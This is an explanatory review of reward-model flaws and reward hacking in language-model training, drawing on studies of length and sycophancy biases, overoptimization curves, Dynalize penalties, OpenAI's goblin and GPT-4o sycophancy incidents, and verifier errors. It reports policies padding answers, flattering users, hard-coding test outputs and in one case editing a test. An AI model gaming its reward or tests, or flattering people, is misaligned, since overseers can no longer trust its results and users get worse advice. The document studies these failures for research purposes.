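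The mechanism is less clear. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while trivia accuracy fell by 0.15, so the policy may have become less accurate for some other reason, such as leaving out steps that had helped it recall facts. The researchers also chose a fixed penalty rather than estimating how much the reward model overvalued length. Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model penalises long correct maths solutions, so a further penalty could be an overcorrection as much as a substitution.

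Eight models wrote 14,375 responses to people describing personal conflicts. The responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery, though it did not detectably do so in the GRPO experiment.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None reported enough to rule out substitution. Quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, including two where the drop appeared in the reviewers' own re-tests. One of those two was Fein and colleagues' method. Another twelve reported improvements in trained policies or selected responses but did not track a full set of other shortcuts. This gap in the evidence does not show that most of the corrections failed.

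### Correcting several features at once

If shortcuts are correlated, correcting several together might work better than correcting each separately. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this for seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

Their method changes the weights w in the reward model's final weighted sum. First, they train a small network on the hidden states so that one of its outputs tracks each feature. They use natural differences between responses and, for most features, rewrites that deliberately add or remove the feature. Next, they find the direction C in the hidden state that varies with each output, and reduce the weights along it:

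w′ = w − λ × (w · C / C · C) × C

This is closely related to Fein and colleagues' intervention, because removing a direction from the hidden state has the same effect on the score as removing it from the weights. In the two-number example, changing the weights from (1, 0.5) to (1, 0) also gives a score of 3. BiasReducer adds a way to choose the corrections. For each feature, it uses the strength λ that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than 2 points. For a new dataset, it ranks the features by how strongly the reward varies with them and how much each correction would change the scores, then applies up to four corrections.

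Average accuracy across five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, another test of superficial preferences. The largest gain was on a new test, Arena-StyleConflict, where accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%.

Liu and colleagues built the test from real votes. They kept only pairs in which one response was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, and in which the voter chose the shorter response. A rule that always picked the shorter response would score 100%, so the test can't detect overcorrection. The corrected models average 50.8%, about what random choice would score. They have lost most of their tendency to choose the longer response in these pairs, but the result doesn't show that they can identify when readers would prefer the shorter one. A test that also included pairs in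 which the voter chose the longer response would be more informative.

The method also has access to the test responses, but not the votes, when it selects its corrections. A developer could do the same with samples from a policy, but would have to repeat the selection as the policy's writing changed.

The more relevant evidence for the objection comes from training policies. Liu and colleagues ran GRPO on two small models with the original and the corrected version of RM-Mistral-7B. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results, rating quality from 1 to 10:

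| Policy | Reward | Quality | Needless verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Corrected | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Corrected | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

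With the corrected reward, both policies padded and flattered less than with the original, so they evidently did not replace padding with flattery. Judged quality was higher for one policy and about the same for the other. But the comparison did not measure stated confidence or factual accuracy, both of which worsened when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length. Measuring them in these same policies would most directly test whether correcting several shortcuts together stops policies from switching to others.

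## What happens when a policy is trained against the score

A reward model's mistakes do more harm in training than in a test. A test uses responses that somebody else selected, so if the reward model favors jargon, that changes the result only for pairs that differ in jargon. In training, the policy writes new responses at every step, and each update makes the highest-scoring ones more likely, whether they scored well on merit or by mistake.

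### How a small error grows

Selecting for high scores also selects for errors. Suppose a score is the response's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with an average of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the quality to expect from a response with a known score:

expected quality = score × V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance of quality and E is the variance of the error. If V is 1 and E is 0.25, a response that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1.6 and an expected error of 0.4. For a response that scores 4, both double, to 3.2 and 0.8. Errors of this kind make the score overstate the policy's progress, but they don't make the policy worse.

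Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better among the training pairs, the reward model may give higher scores to longer answers in general. That works while the policy writes 200 or 300 words. But the score keeps rising with length, so training pushes the policy towards 3,000 words, where the training pairs provide no evidence that longer is better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives a similar explanation. Strong optimisation moves the policy towards text that was rare in the scorer's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

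Small effects also compound over many updates. Suppose a policy uses a stock opening in 1% of its responses, and each training step raises the odds of that opening by 5%. The share reaches 10% after 50 steps, 57% after 100 and more than 99% after 200. The reward model's error on each response with that opening is the same as at the start, but nearly all responses now have the opening.

### The curves of 2022

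Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to measure how true quality changes during training. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used this "gold" model to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

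They measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point with the *KL divergence*. This is the average, over the trained policy's responses, of the natural logarithm of

(probability under the trained policy) / (probability under the starting model)

If a typical response has become 55 times as probable, the KL divergence is about 4. The researchers used its square root, d, as the distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

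R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

For best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks one, it followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

In both formulas, α sets how fast quality rises at first and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. The first formula peaks where its slope, α − β ln d − β, is zero. That gives

d at the peak = e^(α/β − 1), and R at the peak = β × (d at the peak)

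Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. The peak is then at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5:

| Distance, d | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 (peak) | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 16 | 256 | −1.74 |

In the experiments, the small reward model's own score kept rising, roughly in proportion to d. A developer who watched only that score would have seen steady progress before and after the peak.

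Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the peak gain from 1.79 to 3.09 and moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a lower β in reinforcement learning while α hardly changed, so the main advantage of a larger model was that the policy could be trained against it for longer.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they raised n to 60,000. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending the run early would. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

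All these experiments used GPT-3 models, and the gold model was itself a reward model. The setup therefore measures how the small models' errors grow, but not any difference between the recorded preferences and what people really want.

Later work supports the general shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Penalising length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

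The 2022 experiments did not yield a clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons, the achievable gain grows roughly like

√(the smaller of K and log M)

Beyond a KL divergence of about log M, the comparisons contain too little information to support further improvement, so a developer with less preference data should stop training sooner.

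To test the rule, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. For the smallest model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but both curves imply steeply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 choices to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. The researchers selected among sampled responses rather than training a policy, and they did not test human preferences.

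### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues looked for the same rise and fall in a recent model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on two tasks. In the first, the policy wrote stories for LitBench's Reddit prompts, and the scores came from a scalar model fitted to human preferences between stories. In the second, it wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and the scores came from the model fitted to psychologists' judgements. Each run lasted 200 steps, and the policy wrote 16 responses to each of 32 prompts at every step.

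They compared training on the reward model alone with a method called Dynalize, which adds penalties as faults appear. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses and their scores. It looks for faults in responses that scored above their group's mean, and may add one new penalty to a list. A smaller judge model then checks every response against the list:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

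GLM 5.2 can detect recurring habits because it reads many responses together. But the judge checks one response at a time, so it penalizes every use of a stock opening, which pushes the opening's frequency towards zero. Dynalize drops a penalty when no response in a sample triggers it, and can restore it if the habit returns.

The researchers estimated true quality with two outside benchmarks. In EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a judge model scores 96 stories on 22 criteria, for a total from 0 to 100. In MindEval, one language model plays a series of patients and another rates the counsellor from 1 to 6.

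| Task | Training | Benchmark peak | Average, steps 150–200 | Final benchmark score | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |

On both tasks, the policies with the higher reward had the lower benchmark scores. The policy trained with the reward model alone fell 4.1 points from its peak on the story benchmark while its reward continued to rise. Dynalize's policy fell only 1.6 points. A peak is the best of many noisy measurements, so some decline would be likely even if quality had levelled off. That can't easily explain the whole gap between the policies, because the gap also appears in the averages over the last 50 steps.

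Instead of using Dynalize, a developer could stop training at the peak. DeepSeek did something similar when it limited its preference rewards to the last 400 steps. But Dynalize's final policies scored higher than the best checkpoint trained on the reward model alone, by 1.6 points on stories and 0.11 on counselling. Stopping at the peak also requires a measure of quality other than the reward, since the reward doesn't show where the peak is.

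### "Galactic" stories and "Okay" replies

The policies trained on the reward model alone developed strong pattern defects. By the end, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. In counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, the habit grew the same way until a penalty covered it. The penalties in that run include one for opening with filler such as "Okay, so", added at step 47.

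Beginning one reply with "Okay" is harmless, but other faults were worse. In one conversation, a patient says he smiled because he met his wife after her dentist's appointment and they had ice cream. The policy trained on the reward model alone responds as if this were how the couple met, with a question about what she was like on their first date. Dynalize's policy responds with a question about whether they went somewhere special. This is a single example, but a psychologist would be unlikely to prefer the reply that misreads the patient.

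The policy trained on the reward model alone declined most on MindEval's measure of whether replies sound natural and free of templates. It scored 3.29 on this measure at the checkpoint with its best overall score and averaged 2.52 by the end. Its other four scores fell by no more than 0.25. Dynalize's policy averaged 3.66.

GLM 5.2 found 20 faults to penalise in counselling and 15 in stories. When the judge applied the 20 counselling penalties to replies from the policy trained without them, more than 90% triggered at least one penalty, and the average reply triggered more than four. Dynalize's replies triggered fewer than two on average, but that policy had trained with the same penalties. One early penalty for stories covered random foreign characters and broken phrases, so the reward model apparently gave good scores to some garbled text, as in Writing-Zero's scalar run.

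The habits also spread to the policy's hidden reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. In the story task, the share of reasoning that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. This is probably because the response depends on the reasoning written before it, so training can reinforce reasoning that leads to a high-scoring response. Naming the forum is harmless by itself, but developers read this reasoning to see why a model acts as it does, and formulaic reasoning is less informative.

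### Retraining the reward model

If a reward model rewards the wrong things, a developer might try retraining it with better examples. Baldo and colleagues tried this in counselling, with about 15,000 new training pairs. In each pair, the preferred reply had a high score and triggered no penalties, while the rejected one triggered at least one. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original examples, trained a new reward model, and then trained a policy against it.

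The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The new reward model was also barely more accurate than the old one on ordinary preference test pairs, at 78.61% compared with 78.48%.

The researchers ran Dynalize with the new reward model and found 15 penalties, which they describe as mostly different from the first set. But both lists penalise stacked questions, long restatements of the patient's words and lectures on why a technique works, so retraining doesn't seem to have removed all the old faults. One new penalty is for replies that are too short, such as a bare "Night." Many of the original penalties were for padding, so the new pairs may have taught the reward model to favour brevity too much.

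Gao and colleagues recommend collecting fresh human preferences at intervals and training new reward models on them as the policy changes. Their formula predicts that dividing the same distance d into k rounds would add βd ln k to the gain, if α and β stay the same in every round. Baldo and colleagues didn't fully test this idea because they retrained only once. They also used labels derived from a language model's penalties instead of new human choices.

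Longer conversations did not solve the problem either. In another run, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, so the reward model had the earlier replies as input and could have given lower scores for repeating them. Benchmark scores still declined when the policy was trained with the reward model alone, but stayed high with Dynalize.

Dynalize can penalise a fault only after the policy has started to show it, and checking every response takes extra computation. The evidence for it is also indirect, because both benchmarks use language-model judges as stand-ins for true quality. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the results, which could favour Dynalize. For counselling, two other judges also put Dynalize ahead, by 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with GLM 5.2's 0.45. The paper reports no such check for stories, and no ratings by readers or psychologists for either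 task.

### OpenAI's goblins

Similar habits have reached products that millions of people use. OpenAI's post *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) reports that the company's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI considered this too small to be alarming at the time, but the increase after GPT-5.4 was larger.

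The creatures appeared most often in responses to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were, or whether the words themselves raised them. Playful responses probably mention goblins more often, so a reward for playfulness could produce the same result. Either way, training on the reward would make goblins more common.

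The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins grew by nearly the same proportion without them. For example, if mentions rose from 1% to 4% of Nerdy responses, they might rise from 0.02% to 0.08% of other responses. The same parameters produce both kinds of response, so training that changes one can also change the other.

OpenAI describes a second way that goblin references can spread. Developers often fine-tune models on responses that earlier models wrote. If some of those responses mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them as part of normal writing, and its own outputs may become training data in turn. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with an unusual number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

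To fix this, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered out training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so goblin mentions rose again in that model, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction instead. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the opening: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". The instruction allows creatures that are clearly relevant to the request.

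GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often because OpenAI had retired the personality. OpenAI's post gives no results for a model trained from the start without the faulty reward and on the filtered data, so it doesn't show how well those two changes worked. Filtering by a list of words also misses any habit that nobody has noticed.

### Too much weight on a thumbs-up

The GPT-4o episode a year earlier was more serious because the model had started giving people worse advice. OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version the next day.

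That week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, involving memory, fresher data and a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

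A weighted sum shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs ratings have weight w, the honest reply's total is 0.8 + 0.3w and the flattering reply's is 0.6 + 0.9w. The flattering reply has the higher total when w exceeds one-third, even though its main reward is lower. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings.

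OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release:

- **Automated tests.** The results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- **A trial with a small number of users.** They seemed to like the new model. This check had much the same weakness as the new reward, since both relied on users' immediate approval.
- **Expert testers.** Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for.

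OpenAI released the update because it gave more weight to the trial than to the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the numbers look good.

### Which repair fits which cause

These failures need different fixes. In the Dynalize experiments, the reward model made poor predictions about unusual replies, so fresh human judgements of those replies might help. In the GPT-4o update, the feedback itself favoured agreement, a kind of error that the 2022 experiments leave out. Even a perfect model of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have rewarded flattery, so OpenAI needed to use a different signal or give this one less weight.

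In the goblin case, each response might have deserved its reward, since one little goblin in a playful answer can be charming. The problem was that goblins appeared too often and spread to users who hadn't asked for a playful style. Scoring single responses more accurately would not necessarily have prevented this. OpenAI had to count words across many responses and compare the settings in which they appeared.

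### Flawed tests can be exploited too

Defenders of learned scorers can reply that policies exploit outcome-only rewards too. A program that checks answers can reject a right one (a *false negative*) or accept a wrong one (a *false positive*). For example, if the tests for a sorting function use only three lists, a policy can pass by writing a function that stores the three sorted lists and returns them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that as false positives become more common, the average reward can rise while real performance falls. In an extreme case, VARL's numbers task, the policy edited the test.

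A checker's random mistakes do less harm than consistent ones, as with learned scorers. Suppose a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones at random, so right answers earn 0.90 on average and wrong ones 0.05. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to correct the reward when the error rates are known. Subtracting 0.05 and dividing by 0.85 restores the averages to 1 and 0. But correcting for an average error rate helps little against the stored lists, because they pass every time.

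Researchers disagree about how much training adds to such cheating. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In one, training on verifiable rewards is robust to false positives, and any cheating comes from the base model. In the other, training turns rare cheating into a common strategy. The paper argues that both can happen, because what a policy learns on one prompt carries over to others.

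The same problem occurs with rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward rose sharply, but scores from a panel of stronger judges improved much less and levelled off. Training with a stronger judge reduced the gap but didn't eliminate it.

The reply is correct, so an outcome-only reward isn't safe simply because a program computes it. But this doesn't show that the two kinds of reward are equally easy to exploit. A program that compares a number with the answer key is just as reliable on strange text as on ordinary text, whereas a learned scorer tends to become less reliable as the policy's writing changes. Flaws in tests are also often easier to fix. A developer can defeat the stored lists by adding random ones, but no extra test case would reveal that "galactic" appears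 in too many stories.

Combining both rewards removes only some of the risk. A conditional bonus gives wrong answers no credit for style, but it still applies to every correct response. If the quality scorer gives higher scores to replies that begin with "Okay", a policy can solve every problem and still learn to begin every solution that way.

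## Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

Developers test reward models against human choices because they assume that a model that matches those choices more often will train a better policy. This is reasonable, since a model that usually scored the worse response higher would train a worse policy. But the assumption can fail in three ways.

Test pairs usually come from models other than the policy being trained, so a reward model may be accurate on them but not on the policy's own responses. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of score differences, which determines the advantages in GRPO. And it counts random mistakes the same as mistakes that all favour one feature.

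### Equal accuracy, opposite effects

Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs of responses, and the worse response is longer in 250 of them. A reward model that misjudges 250 pairs at random has the same 75% accuracy as one that misjudges exactly the pairs in which the worse response is longer.

Suppose the policy sometimes pads its answers, and padding always makes an answer worse. The reward model with random errors scores the plain version higher three times out of four, so training makes padding less common. The reward model with length errors always scores the padded version higher, so training makes padding more common, and this reward model's accuracy falls as the policy changes. If the worse response eventually becomes the longer one in 80% of the policy's own pairs, this reward model is right on only 20% of them, while the other is still right on 75%.

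*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer responses. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, response length stayed much more stable, and the policy did better on Arena-Hard after an adjustment for style. A higher RewardBench score for the reward model did not necessarily lead to a better Arena-Hard result for the policy, and the paper concludes that the reward model's weaknesses under training mattered more.

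*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes versions of accuracy that account for how much harm each wrong ranking would do in training. These usually predicted a policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

Doubts about accuracy tests were already common in 2024. That year, Wen and colleagues questioned whether accuracy predicts training results, and Ivison and colleagues found that reward models with different accuracies trained similarly good policies (both cited by Malik and colleagues).

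### Picking the best sample and training a policy

The experiments with RewardBench 2 show that the benefit of a more accurate reward model depends heavily on how a developer uses it. In best-of-n sampling, the reward model only ranks finished responses from a fixed model. Malik and colleagues had Tülu 3 8B SFT, a version of Tülu 3 from before preference training, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it rated highest for each prompt. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they selected.

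That is a strong result, but six of the seven benchmarks mainly test skills such as maths, coding, factual knowledge and following instructions. Only AlpacaEval 2 rates responses in general, so we can infer little from the correlation about picking the better written of two correct responses.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the same Tülu model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), using 17 reward models in turn. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. The results fall into four groups:

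| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, with training prompts like the policy's | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

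The three Llama-based reward models had the highest scores on RewardBench 2 and picked the best samples, but the policies trained with them were barely better than the starting model. Among the nine ordinary Tülu-based reward models, a 19-point difference in benchmark score had almost no effect on the policy.

Across all 17 reward models, the benchmark score and the PPO result have a correlation of about 0.72 in the published figures. Without the three that were deliberately trained on reversed preferences, the correlation is about −0.72. The benchmark can therefore identify a useless reward model, but in this experiment it was a poor guide for choosing among the 14 decent ones for PPO. For best-of-16 sampling, the correlation among those 14 is about 0.66.

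Besides the reward model's score, it mattered whether the reward model came from the same line of models as the policy and whether it had been trained on similar prompts. The reason is unclear, and only five reward models failed to match the policy in lineage or prompts. The gap between matched and mismatched reward models remained when the researchers weakened the KL penalty. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model rather than download the highest-scoring model.

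The PPO figures are also somewhat inflated, because each comes from the best checkpoint across several training settings. A policy that improved and then got much worse would still have a good score in the table.

### An accurate teacher can be a slow one

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain another way that accuracy can mislead. Suppose a policy writes four responses, A to D, from best to worst, and two reward models score them:

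| | A | B | C | D | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from the accurate model | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 6 of 6 |
| Advantages | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 | |
| Scores from the less accurate model | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 5 of 6 |
| Advantages | +0.40 | −0.20 | +0.10 | −0.30 | |

The less accurate model puts B and C in the wrong order, but it reinforces the best response 20 times as strongly. The relevant quantity is the *reward variance*, the average squared distance between the scores of the policy's responses to a prompt and their mean. In this example, it is 0.00025 for the more accurate model and 0.075 for the less accurate one.

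Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to

1 / ∛(reward variance)

If the variance falls to a thousandth of its value, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. The bound applies to improvement in true quality as well as in reward, because a policy that hardly changes can't get much better by any measure. For a simplified kind of policy, an almost wholly inaccurate reward model can provably train the policy faster than a perfect one. It only has to score one excellent response far above all the others, even if it ranks the others backwards.

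A developer could multiply every score by 20, which works if all the gaps are small but doesn't help much if the reward model uses most of its range on responses the policy never writes. For example, a model trained mainly to reject off-topic answers might score them around −5 and every relevant answer close to 5. It would do well on a test with many off-topic answers, but would hardly distinguish between the answers of a policy that stays on topic. For this reason, the researchers put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing variances.

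The version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation would also enlarge small gaps between rewards, along with any noise in them, so the effect may be weaker with that version. The main experiments used RLOO, a related algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

In those experiments, the policy was a small model, Pythia-2.8B, and "true quality" meant the score of another reward model, ArmoRM. ArmoRM nearly always chose bold text in Zhang and colleagues' test, so its scores differ from people's preferences. The researchers trained five reward models on ArmoRM's choices, varying the share of response pairs that came from the policy itself. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

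| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with small gaps improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first few passes through the prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the policy's ArmoRM score faster than training on ArmoRM itself.

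After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in ArmoRM's score, while accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy does harm, because the researchers deliberately built one accurate reward model that trains the policy slowly, and with so few reward models, that one strongly affects the result. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

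Accuracy matters more as training continues. With an imperfect reward model, ArmoRM's score levelled off sooner and could fall. High variance alone doesn't make a reward model good, since one that strongly favours long responses can also have high variance. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance raised its own reward most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best policies. Which reward model worked best depended on the starting policy, which may partly explain why the Llama-based reward models trained Tülu so poorly.

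The table also shows that testing a reward model on other models' responses can be misleading. The reward model trained without the policy's responses was the most accurate of the trained models on pairs of responses from other models, but the least accurate on pairs from the policy itself. The researchers found that reward models like this were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

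### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

When a judge writes out its reasons, developers can check those as well as its accuracy. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. They then used each judge to train Qwen3-8B with the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

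The judges differed in how often they chose the better response for the wrong reason. In one illustration from the paper, a user says a presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and the other is clinical. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic one, but only because it has a bulleted list. A policy trained on such verdicts might learn to add lists rather than to be sympathetic.

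Lai and colleagues define a *fidelity score*, which is the share of all pairs in which the judge both picks the preferred response and identifies the main reasons given in a reference explanation:

fidelity score = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with the wrong reasons)

On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B judged similar shares of pairs correctly (74.7% and 74.1%), but RRM-32B gave the wrong reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. Their fidelity scores, which count only pairs judged correctly for the right reasons, were therefore 30.6% and 44.5%.

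The researchers then calculated how well each measure predicted the average performance of the trained policies. The paper doesn't state how many judges it compared, but the ones it names come to seven. The last two rows below leave out RRM-32B and follow from the paper's published scores:

| Correlation with the policy's performance | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
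| Accuracy, all judges | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Fidelity score, all judges | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity score, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The fidelity score is ahead in every column, but much of the gap comes from a single judge. Also, six of the seven judges are Qwen3 models or versions of them that the researchers trained, so the result may not hold for other kinds of judges.

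The reference explanations are another weakness. Gemini 3 Pro wrote them, sometimes from human comments and sometimes from the preference label alone, and it also decided whether the judges' reasons matched them. Its decisions agreed well with human decisions on a sample of 53 cases. But Gemini 3 Pro also had by far the fewest mismatches of any judge tested, so the score may partly measure whether a judge reasons like Gemini. A judge's stated reason may also not be what produced its verdict, and the measure can't be used on a scalar model.

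Training results are better evidence that a judge's reasons matter. When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B as a judge on verdicts alone, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with the wrong reasons also rose, to 46.9%. When they rewarded it only if both the verdict and the reasons were right, that share fell to 29.2%. Training a policy with the verdict-only judge raised its average score from 53.9 to 59.4, while training with the second judge raised it to 61.7.

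### Tests that resemble the task

A test of the specific quality a developer wants might predict training results better than a general test does. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), which used 17 reward models to train policies with GRPO, offers some support for this. The reward models' accuracy on the paper's own test of cultural knowledge and norms explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results, while their accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual test, explained less than 10%.

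In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about individual users' preferences. Their test has 2,830 pairs in which both responses are good in general, but only one meets the user's needs. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with six scalar reward models, and a language model judged how well its responses met users' needs.

The rank correlation between reward model accuracy and results was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for PPO. On two earlier tests of personal preferences it was 0.14 or lower. Even 0.37 is weak, though Ma and colleagues describe their benchmark as a faithful predictor. With six reward models, two unrelated rankings would match at least that well about a quarter of the time.

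| Reward model | Average accuracy | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.077 |
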